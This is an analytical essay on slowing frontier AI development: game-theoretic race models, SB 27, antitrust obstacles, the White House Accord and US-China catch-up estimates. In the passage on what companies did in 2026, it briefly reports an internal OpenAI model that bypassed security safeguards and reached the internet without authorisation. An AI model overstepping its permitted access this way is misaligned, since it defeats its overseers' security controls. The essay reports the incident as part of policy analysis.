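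The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause to lead to an international agreement because, as Lifland explains, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Larsen and Dean similarly think the year their cap on R&D compute might provide is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to create a more durable system.

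Amodei prefers to limit the rate of progress starting now, in what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". This burdens companies less each month than a pause would, and researchers keep getting stronger models to study. Dean Ball of OpenAI says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Companies could probably tolerate that for a long time. But a slowdown that few people notice does little to convince other governments that the danger is serious.

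Much of the disagreement depends on how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the main task is to use limited political will at the right time. If Lifland is right that safety work will take many years, there is too little political will today however it is used, and a first slowdown is valuable mostly for the support it creates.

### Twelve months, spent three ways

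Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that companies and governments will tolerate 12 months of delay in total, and that dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive in two years. They could use all 12 months now, save them all for the last months before those capabilities arrive, or use three now and nine later. Suppose also that researchers learn 1 unit a month with today's models and 3 units a month with the much stronger models available later. A slowdown now is certain to happen, but a late one has only a 50 per cent chance of starting in time.

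| How the 12 months are used | Chance that the late part happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All now | none planned | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| All late | 50% | 0.5 × 12 × 3 = 18 |
| 3 now, 9 late; the early part changes nothing | 50% | 3 + 0.5 × 9 × 3 = 16.5 |
| 3 now, 9 late; the early part builds will | 70% | 3 + 0.7 × 9 × 3 = 21.9 |
| 3 now, 9 late; the early part causes a backlash | 30% | 3 + 0.3 × 9 × 3 = 11.1 |

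If a month of slowing late is worth three months of slowing early, waiting is better as long as the late slowdown has more than a one in three chance of happening. In general, that chance multiplied by the value of a late month relative to an early one must exceed 1. Waiting is therefore best when researchers can learn much more from strong models than from current ones, the warning signs are clear, and governments have already prepared to carry out a slowdown.

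Using all 12 months now is best when a late slowdown is unlikely, or when the most important work does not depend on stronger models. Securing model weights and training inspectors, for example, take time and become less useful if finished too late, so a late month might be worth less than an early one.

Slowing in instalments is best only if the first slowdown makes a later one more likely. In this example, it has to raise the chance of a late slowdown from 50 to about 56 per cent to do better than waiting. That seems achievable if the first step is short, requires little sacrifice and helps regulators learn something. A first step that requires a lot of sacrifice and does little visible good could easily make a later one less likely.

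The AI Futures Project would reject the fixed limit of 12 months. If a year's pause now led to an agreement that added another 12 months in the final stretch, the total value would be 12 + 36 = 48. Even a one in six chance of such an agreement would raise the value of pausing now to 12 + 36/6 = 18, the same as waiting. People who agree about the danger can disagree about timing because the best choice depends heavily on a small chance of agreement that nobody can estimate well.

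### The Swift Centre forecast

Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel of Swift Centre forecasters to estimate how long deliberate slowdowns will delay AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters gave probabilities for delays of at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, first from measures the US government imposes and then from any deliberate pacing, including voluntary measures. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, 8 December 2026) reports a pooled forecast of a 19 per cent chance that pacing of any kind causes a delay of a year or more.

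The 12 months in the example above are therefore optimistic. Oscar interpolates between the four thresholds and gets a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight, which is higher because of a small chance of very long delays. Some forecasters thought existing voluntary measures might already have secured a one-month delay.

Longer delays would probably require government action, which the forecasters considered more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. But if AI advances very quickly, the government may not act in time. Four forecasters put the chance of even a one-month delay from government measures at 25 to 30 per cent, and four put it at 55 to 70 per cent. The four who gave the lower estimates tended to expect powerful AI soonest.

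Oscar suspects that the panel may underrate the chance that a short pause gives people time to recognise the danger and legislate a longer pause. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and how likely it was to agree to a deal.

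## Whether a slowdown creates races between companies

A company that slows down gives both itself and its competitors more time. If the competitors use that time to overtake it, the company may rush to catch up, and the slowdown could leave every company working faster and less carefully than before. In the July petition, which akrolsmir says now has 1,386 signatories, employees cite "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Whether that pressure also rules out slowing down together depends on what each company would do if it knew the others had slowed.

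### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Axios calls the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused. Suppose companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. The table ranks the outcomes for A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and B's ranking mirrors A's.

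| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| A races, B slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B slows, and 2 instead of 1 by racing if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed.

In the assurance game, A would rather slow down together with B than win a race that might end in disaster. Its best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If we treat the ranks as amounts, A should slow down when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If falling behind alone were much worse, say −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80 per cent confident. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down together may therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

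In an assurance game, reliable information about what the other company is doing can be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B had slowed, so someone has to penalise racing. With the numbers above, a penalty of 2 would make slowing A's better choice whatever B did.

Public statements cannot show whether companies would slow down if their rivals did, because a company that plans to race also benefits from persuading its rivals to slow. A company reveals more by accepting or refusing inspections that would expose cheating, and by holding back or speeding up when a competitor visibly stops.

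Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A company that trusts only itself to build superintelligence safely will prefer winning the race to a joint slowdown, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions companies give up when they race, which the table does not show. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

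Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

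With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams both take full precautions. Risk is also higher when μ is small, because skipping precautions then has more effect on who wins.

The risk is higher when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. With two teams and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

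This suggests how one company's slowdown could make a race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues do not model slowdowns. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50 per cent risk. If it stops until its lead is 0.2 and then resumes racing, the risk rises to 80 per cent. The model also implies that inspectors should check whether a company is complying without telling its rivals how capable the company's AI models are.

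But the model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which precautions always slow a team down and teams cannot make agreements. Real companies release one AI model after another, and customers may prefer the safer ones. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The race model is more useful for identifying which conditions make a race dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

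### Existing races and new ones

AI companies were racing long before any of them slowed down. A slowdown causes a race only if some company then works faster, buys more chips or takes fewer precautions than it otherwise would have. If Anthropic loses six weeks and OpenAI carries on as planned, OpenAI gains on Anthropic, but neither company has sped up. This can still do harm. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious companies catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

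A leader can also intensify the race by not slowing down. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If followers work hard mainly to keep up with the leader, a slower leader could reduce the pressure on them. A slowdown could still cause new races in four main ways, each under particular conditions.

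### Followers catch up with a leader that has stopped

If the leading company stops, its competitors will be tempted to overtake it if they are free to continue, can make progress without its help, and are close enough to catch up before it resumes. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its lead. A 14-day waiting period would hardly change the companies' ranking. The greater danger may come when the former leader resumes and cuts precautions to try to regain its lead.

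The obvious remedy is to bind every company near the frontier to the slowdown. A company can also slow down and then resume if others don't join, as Irving proposes. A ceiling on the capability of the best models lets followers catch up with the leader but not overtake it, provided the ceiling covers everyone. The leader has the most to lose from such a rule, so it is the company most likely to oppose it.

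Alaga and Schuett warn in *Coordinated pausing* that when several auditors can trigger a pause, developers who are behind may want to trigger one to catch up. An auditor that no developer controls and that uses the same tests on every developer would make this harder.

### Companies rush to train before a rule takes effect

The United States carried out more than 30 nuclear tests in Nevada between the announcement of the 1958 test moratorium and its start. AI companies would have a similar reason to hurry if a rule came with long notice and treated work finished before the deadline more leniently. To speed up, they would also need spare chips or chips they could divert from serving customers.

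A California bill shows how the details affect this incentive. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. It would take effect on 1 April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The bill would impose both an R&D compute cap and a waiting period on the largest developers. Legislators have not yet chosen the cap's percentage or the length of the wait.

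The waiting period would run from the last change to a model's weights. If it applies to existing models, a company would gain little by finishing one on 31 March, because the next day it would have to stop using that model for research until the wait ended. With a 90-day wait, it would have to finish by 1 January to use the model freely on 1 April.

The R&D compute cap creates a stronger incentive to rush, because experiments run before April would not count towards it. A company could move some chips from serving customers to research in the first quarter, then move them back. Legislators could discourage this by calculating each company's share over a period that begins before the rule takes effect. Shorter notice would also help, and Lifland and colleagues already worry that April is too late. One of them thinks there is a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by May 2027.

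### Companies stockpile chips and staff for the restart

A pause with a known end date gives companies a reason to prepare for that date. If a rule limits how they use chips but not how many they own, each may buy more because it fears its rivals will restart with more. The stockpile doesn't have to be expensive, because the chips can serve paying customers until the pause ends. For the same reason, regulators would struggle to tell stockpiling from ordinary growth.

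A company can also keep capabilities researchers in reserve by moving them to safety work during a pause and moving them back the day it ends. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dozens of staff Anthropic moved to safety and security in recent months will stay there indefinitely. This is more reassuring than a temporary transfer, though the company could still reverse it.

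AI Impacts suggests ending a slowdown gradually, which would also make stockpiles less valuable because extra chips would give nobody a sudden advantage. Tying each increase in the limit to safety results would also keep companies from knowing in advance when the limit will rise. From July 2027, SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services set a minimum amount of compute for safety, which would tie up some of the chips. The office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways.

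### Competition moves to unrestricted work

If a rule restricts one kind of work, companies will switch to unrestricted work that gives them much the same advantage. Lifland and colleagues' main criticism of SB 27 is that it allows this. Its waiting period and cap cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold can probably beat the larger but older models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. A company could therefore do its research with small new models, and the race would continue. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

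They also see a danger that frontier developers will outsource research. A start-up could use a large company's newest model without waiting, and the start-up's work would not count towards the large company's compute cap. If the large company later obtained the results, it would have avoided both the wait and the cap. Legislators could treat research that a developer buys or commissions as the developer's own, but ideas can also spread through hiring and publication.

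A company might also escape the slowdown by reorganising its spending to fall outside the definition of a large developer, which covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months. Developers could also count their computing operations in a way that produces a low figure, and those with many kinds of chips would have the most options for doing so.

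Some of this movement would be harmless, or even useful. Companies that can't compete on capability may compete on price, reliability or safety. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If companies can earn as much by selling what they already have, slowing together becomes more attractive, and their situation moves closer to an assurance game.

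### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic promised in June to slow down if others verifiably did the same, which is consistent with the preferences of a player in an assurance game. The promise required no sacrifice at the time, but Anthropic later gave its competitors better evidence of those preferences by accepting embedded evaluators and postponing a training run without waiting for anyone else.

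A day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, not private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But when Amodei published his plan on 12 September, Altman agreed with it within hours. He also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026).

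OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

Other companies have offered less. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said he agreed with Amodei, but this did not commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that he had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Meta's chief scientist and other employees signed the July petition, but their signatures did not bind the company.

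Other companies did not obviously speed up after OpenAI partially paused its training in the summer. Siegler compared the mood to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement. This is weak evidence, because Siegler was writing partly about releases, and companies could have slowed those while continuing internal research at full speed. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which could itself have delayed releases.

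Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay. In a prisoner's dilemma, we would expect a company that slows alone to lose, but this delay was short, and investors may have welcomed better security or expected regulation to follow. Unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have raised the price. The rise suggests at most that a company can postpone one training run without alarming its shareholders.

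For small slowdowns in which companies sacrifice little, all this fits an assurance game, where each company is willing to slow down if it expects the others to do the same. No company has yet stopped for long enough to lose its lead, so it is unknown whether the same holds for longer slowdowns, which matter more.

### Whether companies could simply stop

Critics such as the technology executive Steven Sinofsky and the economist Christian Catalini say companies worried about their own work could simply stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported the same objection to the July petition, along with accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China.

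The usual objection to one company stopping is that it would mainly change who leads. That is a good reason not to stop permanently and alone, but not a reason to avoid less drastic steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that they can delay training, move staff and let in evaluators without a law requiring it. Critics are right that companies can do more by themselves, but doing so would not restrain a competitor that wanted to race.

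The critics might add that very few people need to agree. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and that they are rich, capable and well connected. She thinks they would probably manage to arrange a mutual pause, including its verification, if they decided together that they wanted one. She also asks what would stop them from reaching an agreement with China's leader.

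Five months later, these four men publicly agreed within a day that pacing was needed. Grace was right that getting them to talk was easy. But they did not agree on a speed, a start date or a way to settle disputes, and a real pause would also need Meta and other companies to join. The exchange soon led to a lawsuit, an obstacle that her short essay does not discuss.

A more hostile explanation for the companies' interest in pacing is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drugmakers designing an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market.

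The charge that AI companies support regulation because they would profit from it is plausible for some proposals. If every developer had to pay for the same tests, small companies would suffer most, and limits on open models would remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products. The charge is much less convincing for SB 27, whose cap and waiting period would apply only to the largest developers and so help smaller companies catch up. President Trump has also questioned why AI leaders want regulation that he says could bankrupt them, a claim that is hard to reconcile with this charge. Companies can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, so the best way to judge any proposal is by whom it would burden.

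### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Alaga and Schuett, writing in 2023, proposed a scheme that would pause only particular work, and only after a warning sign:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
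4. The developer contains the model, investigates what went wrong and adds safeguards.
5. Companies resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Because the third step applies to everyone, a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind its competitors by reporting it. It is hard to decide what counts as failure and which models are similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. Agreeing on a threshold is much harder than agreeing on the principle of pausing. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

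They describe four versions of the scheme and favour a mutual auditor as a compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. Felstead later assessed how each would fare under American antitrust law:

| Version | Who checks compliance | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | High, and possibly illegal in itself |
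| Mutual auditor | A shared auditor | More defensible, but one failure still stops several companies |
| Required pausing | A regulator | Mostly disappears, because companies are obeying a law |

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause could look like such an agreement, since rivals would be promising not to develop or sell products.

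Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as one. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward an agreement meant to address catastrophic risks, but a company that relied on that leniency could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. The features that make a pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments and penalties for defection, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

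The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that four paying subscribers accuse these companies of agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the public replies to Amodei on 12 September and the July petition. They do not object to a company deciding alone to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

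The subscribers would have to show that the exchange of posts amounted to an agreement. They may also find it hard to prove harm if the companies respond to a slowdown by giving customers more compute. But the case could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers will now advise executives to say less to one another about how fast they plan to go.

Amodei wants the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in their safety. Altman is right about embedded evaluators, which each company can hire alone, but the legal risk comes from a shared speed limit.

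AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

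Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss prices and customers. A narrower solution would protect only specified safety discussions, and Lawfare cites the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information as a precedent. Felstead thinks a law requiring companies to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. The same reasoning favours SB 27, because companies that obey a legal limit do not need to agree on one.

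### The White House Accord and SB 27

The federal government has so far coordinated safety practices but not a slowdown. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The Accord covers independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

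These commitments do not limit the speed of development, and Trump used the occasion to support building data centres quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord could still make a later slowdown easier. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors who already know a company's systems could later check how much compute it uses for research. The deadlines also let the companies test whether they can trust each other on a smaller commitment. A company that fails to hire an auditor on time will give its competitors good reason to doubt a promise to slow down, which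 would be much harder to keep.

SB 27 would add the speed limits that the Accord lacks, but it would not require independent verification of companies' compute reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The regulator would have no power to audit the reports in the meantime, so each company would have to trust its rivals' own figures during the period when Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to accelerate most. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support the bill, but they describe a delay of about a year as quite optimistic.

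The penalties may also be too low to stop a company that wants to race. Only California's attorney general could seek them, and the maximum for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Legislators have not yet set the percentage. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company that spends several billion dollars on research might pay to stay ahead.

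## Whether a slowdown by one country lets another overtake it

California and Congress can make American developers slow down, but neither has authority over a company in Beijing. Leavy (2026) made the usual objection in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published four days after Amodei's September essay. Recent estimates put American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped, China would catch up in that time only if its developers could keep up their present speed without new American models to learn from.

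### Why a lead differs from a catch-up time

A lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The two differ because a follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's work through publication, copying, theft or distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). If the leader stops, the follower's own research continues, but diffusion slows because there is less left to copy.

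Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap between the two countries on some scale of capability, and G₀ the gap when the leader stops. Let a be the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's speed is then a + δG, and the catch-up time follows in four steps:

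1. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG).
2. The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ, where t is the number of months since the stop.
3. The follower draws level when G(t) = 0, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a.
4. If u stands for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the stop, the catch-up time is T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

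If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time divided by this lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. Without diffusion this ratio is 1, so the leader can stop for exactly as long as its lead before the follower catches up. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer the leader can stop relative to its lead.

Gan's example has a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress, u/(1 + u), is then about 80 per cent.

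The same example also works in the other direction. Suppose the follower was advancing by 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. A six-month lead is then a gap of 6 units, so δ is 0.8/6 = 0.133. With u equal to 4, T* is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (units) | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
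| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan infers that 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, based on a lead and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project proposed. Both inputs are forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured the share itself. The project put the lead at four to eight months. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 per cent, and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

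Gan also runs a fuller version of the model in which research speeds up as AI improves. In this version, diffusion's initial share is 81 per cent, which implies a very weak follower. The follower's own research would move at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace even if its models were as good as the leader's. That is about the pace that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would achieve.

Chinese companies are probably much stronger than that. Parrack, of Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then move at about 53 per cent of the American pace. In Gan's alternative cases, which keep the six-month lead, a follower at 42 per cent of the leader's pace catches up with a halted leader in 7.6 months, and one at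 71 per cent does so in 6.0. A follower at 53 per cent would therefore need about seven months rather than twelve, only about one month more than the leader's original lead.

### Slowing without stopping

If a leader slows to a steady speed ν, the follower never overtakes it as long as ν is at least a, the follower's own research speed. The gap then tends towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

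In the example above, the leader could slow to a fifth of its former speed without losing its lead. But slowing down shrinks the gap, which leaves the leader less time to react if something goes wrong. At half speed, the gap would settle at (0.5 − 0.2)/0.133 = 2.25 units, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about seven. At a fifth of its former speed, the leader would stay barely in front and have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

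In the fuller model, a leader that spends half its compute on capability research when running at full speed could cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and stay ahead. With Parrack's estimate of the compute gap, the minimum share is about 14 per cent, if Chinese laboratories also spend half their compute on capabilities and compute grows equally fast in both countries. The 15 per cent cap that Larsen and Dean propose is just above that minimum. A much stricter cap would let China overtake unless something also slowed Chinese research.

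### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind. On 12 November 2026, Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The gap seems to have widened, although analysts measure it differently.

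The American lead had looked much smaller in July 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, and its benchmark results seemed to match theirs. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release made a year of unresolved policy arguments urgent all at once.

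But scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warns against taking those results at face value. Time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, matter more for AI research, and for software tasks they double about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a third as long. Release dates can also understate the American lead, because companies use some models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

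### How much of China's progress is copying

Anthropic says that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Two months earlier, it had estimated that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because a crackdown would weaken its competitors.

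Another explanation is efficiency. The research group Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so little compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

If Chinese companies keep up mostly by copying American ones, an American slowdown will slow them too. Lifland and colleagues count this as a benefit of domestic rules in their proposals for pacing, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese companies instead keep up mainly through clever engineering, an American slowdown will have little effect on their speed. Both explanations are probably partly true. We can't tell which matters more from the reported widening of the gap in November,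 because restrictions on chips and on distillation tightened at about the same time.

Gan's model suggests that preventing copying would help moderately. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.3 months.

All these figures are based on gradual diffusion, but someone who stole the weights of the best American model would close the gap in a day.

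### The compute gap and export controls

Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Wang estimated in November that it had about seven times as much. China's own chip production is much smaller relative to the American total than either ratio suggests. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Chinese developers therefore depend heavily on foreign chips, so the size of the compute gap depends on American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

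For years companies could legally get round those controls by renting chips abroad. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study describes how Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and how Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Many Chinese customers had reserved compute in the region for five to seven years.

On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this practice with a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence when they use advanced chips to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires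 licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

Enforcement had been weak. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department stalled action against Megaspeed for months before restricting it and six other firms on 23 November.

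The government has also loosened some controls. The Institute for Progress estimated that a rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 could let up to a million chips into China. If American companies sold that many, Chinese laboratories would get about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

Rhodium Group models the effects of these choices. In its permissive scenario, Chinese companies can rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the government enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

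| Ratio of American to Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. If they were right and strict controls led to fast Chinese production, the ratio in the table would be 5 in 2030, the same as under permissive controls with slow production. But strict controls would still produce a much larger gap than permissive ones in 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research. Strict controls would therefore help a slowdown that starts soon, even if they sped up Chinese production later.

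### The case that the United States can afford to slow

Parrack thinks America's lead over China in compute, which he puts at several years, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. A slowdown that limits research but not data centres would use up some of the research lead and leave the compute lead intact. The United States could then match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

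Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack expects such an advantage to matter in the economy and in war, since a country could set several AI defenders against each attacker. The advantage depends on American and Chinese models being about equally good, because several weaker defenders might not stop one stronger attacker.

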